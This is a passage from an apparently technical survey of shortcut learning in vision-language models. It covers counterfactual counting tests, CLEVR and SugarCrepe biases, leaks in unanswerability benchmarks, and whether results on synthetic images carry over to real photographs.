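| Animals | One leg added | 2 | 94 |
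| Logos | Stripes, circles or other elements changed | 6 | 93 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9 | 89 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26 | 68 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2 | 93 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22 | 43 |
| Optical illusions | Original and altered versions | 51 | 49 |

The average is 17% overall and 11% without the illusions. The illusions raise it because they come with yes/no questions and include unaltered versions. The models answered correctly for 78% of the original illusions and 24% of the altered ones, as one would expect if they often gave the well-known answer to both.

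The perfect scores on unedited images don't prove that the models could count what the pictures showed. A model that has memorized that a Go board has 19 lines in each direction can answer without counting them. If it then answers "19" for a board with 20 lines, it may be using the memorized number because it can't count that many lines.

### Newer models and smaller counts

GPT-5 did better on these images, averaging 31%. It scored 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on animals. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on a new dataset designed to make counting easier. They criticize Vo and colleagues' test for its large counts, its geometric shapes and the narrow range of its edits.

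*CounterCount* has 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects, most with small counts. For each pair, an image generator made a realistic picture, such as a parrot with two legs, and then an edited version with a different count. People checked every pair. Each question had four options, including the usual count and the count in the edited picture.

The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the original images and 49.5% on the edited ones. The study included two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model of the six the paper highlights, scored 64.6% on the edited images.

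The one-factor formula measures how far the models' answers followed the pictures. The models gave the usual count for 91.6% of the original images and 39.1% of the edited ones, so the edit lowered the probability of that answer by 52.5 percentage points. The ideal drop is 100 points. People's majority answer was correct for 98.9% of the original images and 97.5% of the edited ones, so their drop was at least 96.4 points.

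The models gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the images when the edit removed something, such as one of a cat's legs, but for 22 to 36% when it added something. The models may detect extra parts more reliably than missing ones.

These scores probably understate what current models can do, because Alzahrani and colleagues mostly turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and limited the length of their answers. But letting four of the open models reason at length raised their accuracy on edited images by only 3.8 points on average.

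Counting seems to be an especially hard case. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on edited images from five domains. Its score on counting questions fell from 93.2% on the originals to 15.1% on the edited images, where 84.5% of its answers followed the prior. On industrial images, however, its score rose from 72.6% to 85.1% after editing. A low score on edited images is hard to interpret without the score on the originals. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41.5% on edited medical images, but it had scored only 47.6% on the originals, so the edits can explain little of its poor performance there.

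### Artifacts and implausible scenes

An edit may change more than the intended factor. For example, an image generator can blur a leg or leave odd textures. A dog with five legs is also so implausible that a model might reasonably treat the extra leg as a flaw in the picture. Either problem could cause errors that have little to do with shortcuts.

One control is to show the same images to people. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people. Those who saw the images for 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly in 50% of the edited pictures, and those who saw them for two seconds did so in 94%, so the extra legs were clear enough for people to count. At least one model could usually count them too. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, scored 74% on the animals, compared with 2% for the five leading models.

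In *CounterCount*, 77% of the wrong answers matched the usual count. Random errors would match it a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. If unclear pictures were causing the errors, the wrong answers should be spread over several numbers.

Vo and colleagues also drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids with code, and the models still did badly on them, so traces of an image generator can't explain those errors. The errors on generated images didn't depend on who made the generator either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of the animals right even though another Gemini model had produced them. Tripling the images' resolution raised average accuracy by only 2.9 points.

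Another control keeps the edited part, along with any artifacts, and changes what surrounds it. Vo and colleagues did this by removing the background, which produced a 21-point gain, although counting is also easier when a picture has less in it. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the counted parts sharp and blurred the rest, which raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. They note that a feather or a leg can still reveal that the subject is a bird.

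A model that treated the extra leg as a flaw might answer differently if told to expect unusual pictures. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. The models' accuracy on edited images rose to 53.8%, while people given the same warning scored 97.8%. This comparison is fairer than the one without a warning because the people had passed a screening test that included edited images, so they probably expected them anyway.

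As a stronger hint, Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 examples of four- and five-legged animals and stated that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, but a model could get many of these questions right by adding one to the usual number. The same hint raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Vo and colleagues also gave five models the original and edited animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" for only 12% of the pairs. A model that had detected the extra leg but treated it as a flaw would probably still have answered "no".

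It is less clear whether the models fail to detect the extra leg or detect it and then follow the prior. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, while the full model answered "4" for almost all of them. They conclude that the encoder detects the leg and the language model overrides it. But if only the five-legged animals had gone through the editing step, as in the main dataset, the classifier could have relied on traces of the editing, which would itself be a shortcut. The full model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where no familiar count could mislead it, so poor counting explains part of its failure.

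Adding the subject's name is a cleaner experiment because it does not change the original picture. When Vo and colleagues wrote a title such as "Adidas" above each image, average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the *CounterCount* questions made almost no difference, which suggests that recognizing the parrot in the picture was enough to trigger the usual answer.

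### From real errors to generated images

Five-legged dogs are rare, so errors on them do not show which shortcuts matter in ordinary photographs. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from errors on real images and then generated new images to check the suspected cause. One of their examples is a person holding an umbrella in sunny weather, which could lead a model to answer that it is raining. They built the SpuriVerse benchmark in five steps:

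1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might have caused and named the likely cue. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these and corrected the cue where necessary.
3. GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
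4. The image generator Stable Diffusion made ten images from each description. People checked the images and revised the descriptions if the images did not match them.
5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for all 20 images. A case stayed in the benchmark if at least one model met the condition

accuracy without the cue − accuracy with the cue ≥ 0.30.

This left 124 cases, each with the original image and the ten generated images with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. In about a third of the cases, the cue is an object that often appears with the wrong answer, as in the racket rule. One example is a person walking with ski poles but not skiing.

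The last step calculates the difference by applying the one-factor formula to correct answers, but the comparison is less strict than one using an edited pair. Stable Diffusion generates every image from scratch, so the two groups also differ in uncontrolled ways. Each group also has only ten images. If a cue had no effect and a model were right 70% of the time in both groups, chance would produce the required difference in 11% of cases. With three models making independent errors, about 30% of such cues would pass. The actual share was 64%, so chance can't account for most of the 124 cases, but it may account for some.

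Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including the three they had used for selection. On the original images, accuracy ranged from 15% to 38%, while random guessing would score 41%. GPT-4o's 15% is unsurprising, since the benchmark consists of its errors. The other models' low scores are better evidence of shared cues, because models that merely found the questions hard should have scored close to chance. On the generated images, accuracy ranged from 23% to 51%.

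The models scored 64 to 85% on randomly chosen questions from the same four benchmarks. Comparing scores on generated images with and without the cue is a better way to measure the cue's effect. The gap between the benchmark scores and the generated-image scores does not measure it, because the benchmark questions may also be easier in other ways.

Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images rose from 16% to 42% when it was told to describe such features first and then answer without using them. Asking it only to think step by step raised its accuracy to 25%.

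### Training on misleading cases

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on about 70% of the cases and tested them on cues that were not in the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five splits of the cases. "Misleading" refers to the original images of the held-out cases, and "ordinary" refers to the randomly chosen questions.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-11B: misleading | Llama-3.2-11B: ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: misleading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: ordinary |
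|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original misleading images | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated images with the cue | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on the generated images roughly doubled the models' accuracy on misleading cues they had not seen in training. Each test set has only about 25 original images, but the gains are far larger than the variation between splits. Training on ordinary questions had little effect by comparison, so practice with the question format can't explain the gains.

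The same training lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Yang and colleagues interpret the gains as a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and the losses as a sign that models rely on shortcuts to answer some ordinary questions. Their explanation of the losses is plausible, because a shortcut such as inferring rain from an umbrella is usually right.

But the models could also have learned a new shortcut. In all the generated training images, the cue points to a wrong answer, so a model could improve by avoiding whatever answer the most conspicuous object suggests. The useless methods that scored well on VQA-CP worked in a similar way, by avoiding answers that were common in training. This shortcut would also raise accuracy on new misleading cues and lower it on ordinary questions. Pictures of people holding umbrellas in the rain would help distinguish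 the two explanations, because a model that had learned to examine the whole scene would still answer "rainy", but one that had learned to avoid the answer an umbrella suggests would not.

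## Shortcuts that remain in synthetic data

The generated SpuriVerse images may have taught models a new shortcut, because the cue in every training image pointed to a wrong answer. Even a program written to prevent shortcuts can produce such regularities, because its designers can balance only the factors they think of. A synthetic dataset is therefore "clean" only with respect to those factors. For example, CLEVR's designers balanced the answers within each question family and then searched for what they had missed.

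### Description length as a clue

The question-only LSTM scored 42% on CLEVR's counting questions and about 60% on its existence questions, although "yes" and "no" are equally common answers to the existence questions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the length of the object description in an existence question helps predict the answer, because each added attribute reduces the number of objects that fit. A scene of six random objects has a 91% chance of containing a cube, a 23% chance of containing a red cube, and a 6% chance of containing a large red metal cube.

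Rejection sampling doesn't remove this clue, because it balances the answers within each question family as a whole, and questions in the same family can mention different numbers of attributes. Suppose a family has 500 questions with the answer "yes" and 500 with "no". If 300 of the "yes" questions but only 200 of the "no" questions have short descriptions, a model can score 60% by answering "yes" when the description is short and "no" when it is long.

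Questions that compare two numbers, such as "Are there fewer cubes than red things?", provide further evidence. The question-only model that Johnson and colleagues retrained for their 2017 paper scored 73% on "less" questions and 72% on "more" questions, compared with about 51% for always giving the most common answer. The model could have guessed that the longer description fits fewer objects. In the original study, a model that received the image and an average of the question's word vectors did no better than chance. Averaging discards word order, so this model could not tell which words described which group or compare the lengths of the two descriptions.

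Counting answers in CLEVR are also skewed toward low numbers, because the program creates the scene first and most descriptions then fit only a few objects. Always giving the most common answer scored 35%, compared with 9% if all eleven possible answers were equally common. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) describes a generator for questions about videos that works in the opposite order, starting from a balanced set of answers and then building a video and a question for each. Long descriptions could still go with low counts, however, unless the generator balanced the answers at each description length.

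### Effective questions

CLEVR's filters also leave in many questions that a model can answer correctly without carrying out every step. To find them, Johnson and colleagues removed functions from a question's program until they had the shortest version that still gave the same answer for the image. They call the result the effective question.

Their example is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The scene contains a small cube, a cylinder behind it, and a large cube at the back. Both cubes are brown and the cylinder is gray. The full program has seven functions, which the researchers shortened from the beginning:

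1. Without the step that selects the cylinder, "behind" returns every object that is behind some other object, which means the cylinder and the large cube. The program then keeps the cube, and the answer is still "brown".
2. Without "behind", the program keeps both cubes. They have the same color, so the answer does not change.
3. Without the step that selects cubes, all three objects remain, and their colors are brown and gray. This changes the answer, so the researchers went back to the previous version.

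The effective question is "What color is the cube?", which uses four functions. CLEVR bans degenerate questions, but it allows the original question because a reader needs the words "behind the cylinder" to identify the cube.

A model that picks the wrong object can still give the right answer if both objects share the attribute in question, which is common when the attribute has few values. If a scene has two cubes and a model picks one at random, it picks the correct cube half the time. When it picks the wrong cube, the color still matches in about one case in eight, and the material in one case in two. The model would therefore be right about 56% of the time on color and 75% on material without using the relation in the question.

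The models' accuracy on attribute queries fell as the effective questions became longer, but not as the full programs did. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models struggled with long chains of reasoning, and that many of the long questions had not required them.

### Absolute position

A model can also answer some CLEVR questions by using a rough position in the picture instead of the stated relation. One question is about the material of a purple cube "in front of the yellow metal sphere". The image has only one purple cube in its front half, so a model can find the cube there without locating the sphere.

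Balancing the answers cannot prevent this, because relative and absolute position are correlated. If objects were spread evenly across the picture, an object to the right of another would be in the right half three-quarters of the time.

Johnson and colleagues identified these questions by changing what the relations in the programs mean. For example, "right of the sphere" now returned everything in the right half of the picture, wherever the sphere was. If the answer stayed the same, absolute position was enough to answer the question. They then measured accuracy on the other questions, which a model that relied only on absolute position could answer correctly only by luck. The attention model did significantly worse on these attribute queries than on those where absolute position was enough. No model beat the question-only LSTM on counting questions, and none beat always giving the most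 common answer on existence questions. The models had apparently not learned what the spatial words mean, although CLEVR defines those words exactly and balances the answers.

### Wrong captions that read oddly

Many tests of compositionality, the ability to understand how words combine, show a model a photograph with a correct caption and a slightly different wrong one. In several of these tests, programs generated the wrong captions by rules such as replacing a word, swapping two words or shuffling the sentence. These rules can produce captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", which a reader can reject without seeing the photograph.

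*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps. It used two text-only models, one that scores how plausible a statement is and one that scores its grammar, and had each choose the caption it scored higher. On nine of ten existing tasks, at least one of these models beat all 17 versions of CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image. On an attribute test from the ARO benchmark, the plausibility model scored 83% and the best CLIP model 63%.

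To build a better test, they had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were fluent and made sense, and people removed those that happened to fit the image. The researchers then calculated two differences for each pair of captions:

*g*₁ = plausibility(correct) − plausibility(wrong),

*g*₂ = grammar(correct) − grammar(wrong).

They divided the possible values of (*g*₁, *g*₂) into a 100 × 100 grid and kept equal numbers of pairs from opposite cells. So for every pair whose correct caption was more plausible by some amount, they kept one whose wrong caption was more plausible by about the same amount. They also avoided adding "no" or "not" to make a caption wrong, because the word itself would reveal the answer.

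On the resulting 7,512 pairs, the two text-only models scored 49 to 50% and people scored 97 to 100%. The text-only scores result from the selection, because Hsieh and colleagues used the same two models to choose the pairs. These scores do not show that other text-only models would also score near 50%.

In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested a captioning model on SugarCrepe without the images. It scored 82.4%, while a CLIP model that received the images scored 72.9%. Even the best of the 17 CLIP models in Hsieh and colleagues' study averages 81.9% across the seven types of wrong caption.

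One remaining clue was length, because some wrong captions add an object or attribute to the correct one and are therefore usually longer. A language model computes a caption's log-probability by adding up a negative number for each word or part of a word, which favors short captions. By this measure, the language model LLaMA-13B chose the correct caption 92% of the time when the wrong one had an added object. Dividing the sum by the caption's length reduced its accuracy to 16%.

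Style was another clue, because people had written the correct captions for COCO and ChatGPT had written the wrong ones. Training the captioning model on other COCO captions raised its score from 79.0% to 82.4%. Udandarao and colleagues also found that filtering with one model does little to stop related models from using shortcuts. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used scored 53%, but two models from the same family, trained for other tasks, scored 68% and 69%.

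### Traces of editing in unanswerable questions

*From Knowing to Abstaining* found similar clues in tests of whether a model can recognize an unanswerable question. Its audit used probes, which are simple classifiers, trained on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for either the text or the image alone.

It reports results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unanswerable item higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% means the probe scores every unanswerable item higher than every answerable one.

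The audit covered two benchmarks whose papers describe their methods in detail. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) created MM-UPD by altering existing multiple-choice questions. *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used tables, geometry diagrams, photographs and screenshots of code. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Items | How the makers made them unanswerable | Text-only probe | Image-only probe |
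|---|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD, absent answer | Deleted the correct option | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| MM-UPD, unrelated options | Used another question's options | 99.8 | 50.0 |
| MM-UPD, unrelated image | Used another question's image | 50.0 | 84.0 |
| TUBench, tables | Hid information in the table | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| TUBench, geometry | Deleted a condition from the question | 84.3 | 50.0 |
| TUBench, photographs | Wrote new questions about the same photograph | 84.9 | 50.0 |
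| TUBench, code | Altered the code and wrote questions about it | 58.7 | 64.3 |

In each of the first six rows, only the part that the makers changed contains a clue the probe can use.

The 99.8% for unrelated options is less of a concern than it seems, because the intended task is to notice that the options don't fit the question, such as a list of cities for a question about a color, and this doesn't require the image. The 100% for absent answers does indicate a leak, because whether the correct answer is missing normally depends on what the image shows. Human annotators wrote the photograph questions in TUBench, and those contain patterns too.

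Researchers still use these tests. *Dr. No* (November 2026), a paper on getting models to abstain, reports results on MM-UPD. One measure requires a model to answer the original question and decline the altered one, so a model can't score well by always declining. It could still score well by declining whenever it detects a deleted option.

Editing left less clear traces in UNK-VQA, where questions and images were also altered. The probes reached only 51% from the text and 53% from the image.

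*From Knowing to Abstaining* also introduces a replacement, VAD-R, which uses unedited photographs. A language model generated the questions, and a text-only probe removed those whose answerability was easy to predict. On the final test questions, new probes given only the text or only the image were right 48% of the time. But these probes used the same underlying model as the filter, so the result has the same weakness as SugarCrepe's. They were also trained on only 300 questions, while the probes for absent answers were trained on more than 5,500.

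### How generators create and teach shortcuts

In all these cases, a program or fixed procedure applied the same rule many times, with the same side effect each time. A generator's rules affect everything it produces. When many people write questions freely, one person's habits affect only a small part of the dataset, although habits that most people share can still add up.

A side effect becomes a shortcut when it is more common with one answer than with another. Suppose a procedure leaves a trace in a share *p* of the wrong captions, and the same trace occurs in a share *q* of the correct ones. If there are equally many of both,

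P(wrong | trace) = *p* / (*p* + *q*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05, a caption with the trace is wrong 95% of the time. If the designer puts the correct captions through the same procedure, so that *p* = *q*, the probability is 50% and the trace is useless as a shortcut, even if it remains in the captions.

A model also has to learn the connection before it can exploit it. He and colleagues tested 28 models on TUBench without training them for it, and the best identified whether a question was answerable only 69.2% of the time on average. The traces of masking in the tables were evidently not enough to give these models a perfect score on the benchmark as a whole. But training on data from the same generator rewards a model for learning the generator's patterns.

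Hsieh and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning CLIP to reject wrong captions generated by a rule. They then tested it on captions generated by the same rule and on the most similar type of wrong caption in SugarCrepe. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same photographs without the wrong captions.

| Rule used in training | Same rule: without → with | SugarCrepe: without → with |
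|---|---|---|
| Replace a word | 77.1 → 94.5 | 84.8 → 88.3 |
| Swap two words | 68.8 → 94.5 | 70.8 → 76.2 |
| Add a negation | 61.2 → 99.5 | 85.6 → 85.8 |

The models improved by 17 to 38 points on captions made by the same rule but by less than 6 on SugarCrepe. The SugarCrepe type closest to negation is captions with added content, so a small gain there is less surprising. The other two rows are a fairer comparison and suggest that the models mostly learned to recognize the rule's side effects. Similarly, training on questions from the VSI-Bench templates raised scores almost as much without the videos as with them.

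Generated training data can also teach a model limits that are not part of the task. The 2017 model by Johnson and colleagues translated each CLEVR question into a program and then executed the program. When they trained the model only on question families with short programs, it scored 96% on short questions and 55% on long ones. For some long questions, it produced programs that referred to the right objects but left out steps. Further training on questions of all lengths raised its score on long questions to 78%.

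### Checks before release

A designer can start by training one model on the text alone and another on the images alone, then comparing each model's score with the score from always giving the most common answer. The designer should break down the results by question type, since CLEVR's number comparisons contained shortcuts but its attribute queries did not. These checks take little computing time. The stress test by Brown and colleagues, which trains a text-only model on part of the test set, took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. They recommend testing the finished test set even when separate training data exist, because choosing a limited number of questions can introduce patterns that the training data lack.

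Very simple rules, such as choosing the shorter caption or the option in a particular position, are also worth testing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* checks for clues in the answer format by testing models on the same task both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question with five options.

If the designer filters out items that a model can guess, the final check should use different models from those used for filtering. Udandarao and colleagues consider such filtering insufficient and recommend taking correct and wrong captions from the same source. They also recommend scoring models on groups in which they must match several captions to several images. A text-only model prefers the same caption whichever image comes with it, so it cannot match two captions correctly to two images.

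Checks that use only the text or only the images cannot detect the absolute-position shortcut in CLEVR, because the shortcut requires both. To detect it, a designer needs to write down the simpler rule and run it on the scene graphs, as Johnson and colleagues did. The questions on which the rule gives a wrong answer can then form a separate test. If there are too few, the designer can generate more, which is rarely possible with photographs.

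## Whether results on synthetic images hold for real ones

Even if a generator's data contained no shortcuts, the scores would come from generated images, and most people want to use models on photographs. Three different claims could justify the step from one to the other:

- A model that fails at a task on synthetic images also fails at it on real ones.
- A model that succeeds at a task on synthetic images also succeeds at it on real ones.
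- Models that rank higher on synthetic images also rank higher on real ones.

Models' rankings, failures and successes on synthetic images can each carry over to photographs without the others. If three models scored 30, 40 and 50% on synthetic images and 80, 85 and 90% on photographs, their ranking would carry over, but their failures would not. If they scored 91, 92 and 93% on synthetic images and 93, 92 and 91% on photographs, their success would carry over, but their ranking would be reversed.

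Andreas and colleagues argued that a model must succeed on SHAPES, a synthetic dataset, to be reliable at VQA, but that this success does not guarantee reliability. Later results only partly support this view.

### Why a real dataset still needs its own tests

A synthetic test can't reveal the shortcuts in a particular real dataset, and none of the three claims is about those. The racket rule comes from the photographs in COCO and the questions people asked about them. A researcher could generate pictures of rackets in front of soccer fields and find that a model answers "tennis". This would show that the model associates rackets with tennis, but not whether it learned this from VQA v2 or from other text and images, or how many VQA v2 questions it can answer correctly by using that association.

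That number determines how much a shortcut raises the score. If *s* is the share of questions for which the shortcut gives the right answer, then

accuracy = *s* × (accuracy where the shortcut works) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy where it fails).

A synthetic test that reverses the shortcut can at best estimate a model's accuracy on questions where the shortcut fails. Suppose this accuracy is 20%, and the model is always right where the shortcut works. The racket rule works for about 99% of the VQA v2 validation questions it matches, so the model would score 99% on them. In a dataset where the rule worked half of the time, the same model would score 60%. Only counting in the dataset itself can give *s*, the share of questions where the shortcut works.

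Tests with planted correlations have the same limit. CoGenT, the CLEVR test with swapped colors, showed that models learn a link between color and shape if the training data contain one. This is a reason to look for similar links in photographs, but finding them requires examining the photographs themselves.

### The same designs on CLEVR and on photographs

In the 2010s, researchers usually developed a VQA model for either photographs or synthetic scenes and rarely tested it on both. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2019) tested five existing models and their own model, RAMEN, on both kinds of data in *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models*. Two of the existing models came from research on synthetic scenes: MAC, which answers a question through a series of attention steps, and RN, by Santoro and colleagues, which compares pairs of image regions. The other three, UpDown,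 BAN and QCG, came from research on photographs.

To make the comparison fairer, Shrestha and colleagues gave all the models the same image features, which describe objects found by a detector. They used one detector for photographs and trained another for CLEVR. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the "swapped colors" column, the models learned from CoGenT's original colors. For the CLEVR-Humans column, they learned from CLEVR and then answered questions people wrote about CLEVR scenes.

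| Model | CLEVR | Swapped colors | CLEVR-Humans | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.0 | 90.4 | 50.2 | 54.4 |
| RAMEN | 96.9 | 89.1 | 57.9 | 66.0 |
| RN | 96.0 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 61.0 |
| BAN | 90.8 | 79.5 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| UpDown | 80.0 | 72.2 | 54.5 | 64.6 |
| QCG | 46.7 | 53.5 | 28.1 | 57.1 |

Of the six models compared, MAC has the highest score on CLEVR and the lowest on VQA v2. BAN scores seven points below MAC on CLEVR but 13 points above it on VQA v2. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.14, so a model's rank on CLEVR is almost no help in predicting its rank on VQA v2. The rankings on VQA v2 and TDIUC, another dataset of photographs, are much more similar, with a correlation of 0.71. Six models are too few for precise estimates, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

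Shrestha and colleagues trained each model separately for each kind of data. The MAC network that scored 54.4% on photographs had been trained on photographs, not on CLEVR, so its score shows that a design that learns very well from CLEVR can learn rather poorly from photographs. CLEVR and VQA v2 also test different abilities, since few VQA v2 questions require reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that developers over-engineered some of the designs to exploit biases in the data they first used.

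Counting allows a closer comparison because the task is nominally the same in both datasets. MAC answered 95.5% of CLEVR's counting questions correctly. On TDIUC's counting questions, all six models scored below 62%.

High accuracy on CLEVR also did not prevent a design from relying on shortcuts in datasets of photographs. RN scored 96.0% on CLEVR but only 26.7% on VQA-CP, where the common answers change between training and testing. That was the lowest VQA-CP score of the six designs. CLEVR contains few shortcuts for a model to learn, so a high score there can't be used to predict how the same design will perform when its training data contain many.

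RAMEN came second on both CLEVR and VQA v2, so nothing prevents one design from doing well on both.

QCG scored 46.7% on CLEVR, no better than the question-only LSTM in the original CLEVR study, yet it beat MAC on VQA v2. This seems to contradict the claim that failure on synthetic images carries over to real ones, but few VQA v2 questions require the steps that QCG failed to learn. A model that can't compare two objects will presumably fail on questions about photographs that require it, but this will hardly affect its score on a dataset with few such questions.

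### Human questions about synthetic scenes

CLEVR-Humans keeps CLEVR's images and changes only the questions. Johnson and colleagues collected it for their 2017 paper on translating questions into programs. Online workers read some CLEVR questions, then wrote their own about CLEVR images, aiming for questions a smart robot would find hard. They could only ask questions whose answers occur in CLEVR. Three workers then answered each question, and the researchers removed any that most of the three got wrong, which left about 32,000.

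The program-based model scored 95.4% on CLEVR's own questions and 54.0% on the human-written ones. An attention model scored 73.2% and 50.4%, so the program-based model's lead shrank from 22 points to less than four. Both sets of questions used images from the same generator, so unfamiliar images can't explain the drops in accuracy.

The human questions contain words that CLEVR never uses, and people use "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR's exact definitions. Some questions need steps that CLEVR's programs lack, such as "What color is the object with a unique shape?" Johnson and colleagues trained the model further on human questions, changing only the part that translates a question into a program. Its score rose to 66.6%, so poor translation had caused at least some of the earlier drop. A question-only LSTM also gained nine points from such training, reaching 36.5%, which suggests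 that models learn some things from the human questions that don't require the image.

MAC nearly solved CLEVR, but it scored only 50.2% on CLEVR-Humans, where people asked about the same kind of scene in their own words. BAN scored ten points higher. A good result on generated questions may fail to carry over because of the language alone, even when the images are still synthetic.

### Matched chessboards

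Another way to test whether synthetic results hold for real images is to keep the question and the content of the scene the same and change only the kind of image. In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) recreated 80 of their rendered chess scenes as real photographs, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight. Eight vision-language models counted the pieces in both versions.

For each model, the researchers averaged the answers for each number of pieces, then calculated the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the averages for rendered boards and those for real boards. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Both correlations exceeded 0.99 for six of the eight models. The Spearman and Pearson correlations were 0.93 and 0.91 for Gemma3-4B, and only 0.64 and 0.75 for Gemma3-12B.

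The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each one compares a model's results on synthetic images with its own results on real ones, so it doesn't measure how models rank against each other. A model also gets a high correlation if its answers rise with the number of pieces. If it counted the rendered pieces perfectly but reported half as many on every real board, both correlations would be exactly 1.

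The low agreement between Gemma3-12B's answers to the two kinds of image is more informative, because weak counting in general can't explain it. On boards with up to four pieces, the model counted rendered pieces with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for Gemma3-4B.

Counting errors can even change direction between two kinds of rendered scene. GPT-4.1 tended to overcount chess pieces slightly when there were many, but it undercounted playing cards that Arnould and colleagues had rendered with the same software. A bias found on synthetic chessboards may therefore be specific to chessboards.

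### CLEVR scenes and real rooms

In *CVT-Bench*, Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to 100 CLEVR scenes and 100 real rooms. A model is given one view of a scene and must work out how two objects would appear relative to each other if the camera moved around the scene by a given angle. After a half turn, for example, the object on the left would appear on the right.

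Two relations can hold at once, such as "left" and "behind", so the researchers score answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of relations in an answer that are correct) and recall (the share of correct relations that the answer includes). Five models averaged 82.1 on the CLEVR scenes and 73.7 on the rooms, including conditions in which they received written object positions instead of a picture. With pictures, the averages were 78.1 and 68.9.

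Real rooms are cluttered and their labels may be less clear, so scores can be expected to drop somewhat. In a small study with three scenes of each kind, people scored 84.9 on CLEVR and 81.8 on the rooms, a drop of about three points. On the same questions, the models' average fell about nine points, from 79.9 to 70.7. The models' success on CLEVR scenes carried over only in part, and unclear labels probably don't account for most of their drop.

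The pattern of failure carried over better. On both kinds of scene, the models had the most trouble with quarter turns, which exchange left and right for front and behind, and they did worse when a prompt contained several scenes. Rotations of 0° and 360° produce the same viewpoint, so a model should give the same answers for both. With one scene per prompt, the answers agreed 99.1% of the time for CLEVR and 97.9% for rooms. With several scenes, agreement fell to 85.8% and 84.9%.

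The rankings are harder to judge with five models. With one picture per prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and GPT-5.2 second on both kinds of scene. The other three models reversed their order, with Qwen 3.5 Plus, Qwen 3.5 OS and Kimi K2.5 scoring 73.3, 71.8 and 71.0 on CLEVR, and 61.6, 62.8 and 62.9 on the rooms. These differences are small enough that the reversal may be due to chance.

### A failure that did not carry over

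*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading models can fail on simulated images but do well on real ones. A model receives an image and a description of how one object moves, then answers a question about the scene after the movement. The simulated images show rooms in houses, and the real ones come from videos of robots moving objects on tables.

At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.6% on the simulated pictures and 88.4% on the real ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6% and 85.3%. GPT-6 Astra's scores differed most on questions about which three objects are closest, with 23.3% on simulated pictures and 95.4% on real ones. On questions about left and right, it scored 98.0% and 95.0%.

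The models did no better in the simulated rooms when they were given the picture taken after the movement, so imagining the result of the movement was not their main difficulty there, although the simulated scores alone could suggest that it was. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the fine distances that models have to judge in these rooms. People also did worse on the simulated questions, scoring 64.2% compared with 77.2% on the real ones. The robot videos are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which could add to the difference between their real and simulated scores.

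FlowBench's simulated and real questions take the same form but are difficult in different ways. The quarter turns in CVT-Bench are hard for the same geometric reason in a CLEVR scene and in a room, which makes the failure in both less surprising. Before expecting a failure on synthetic images to recur on real ones, a researcher needs to know which step failed and whether that step is equally hard in the real task.

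### Two comparisons of rankings

Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026), in *RealityBench*, compared rankings on rendered images with rankings on photographs. They work at Relantic, a company in Ohio, and rendered eleven kinds of scene from rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair. For three questions, they also had real photographs:

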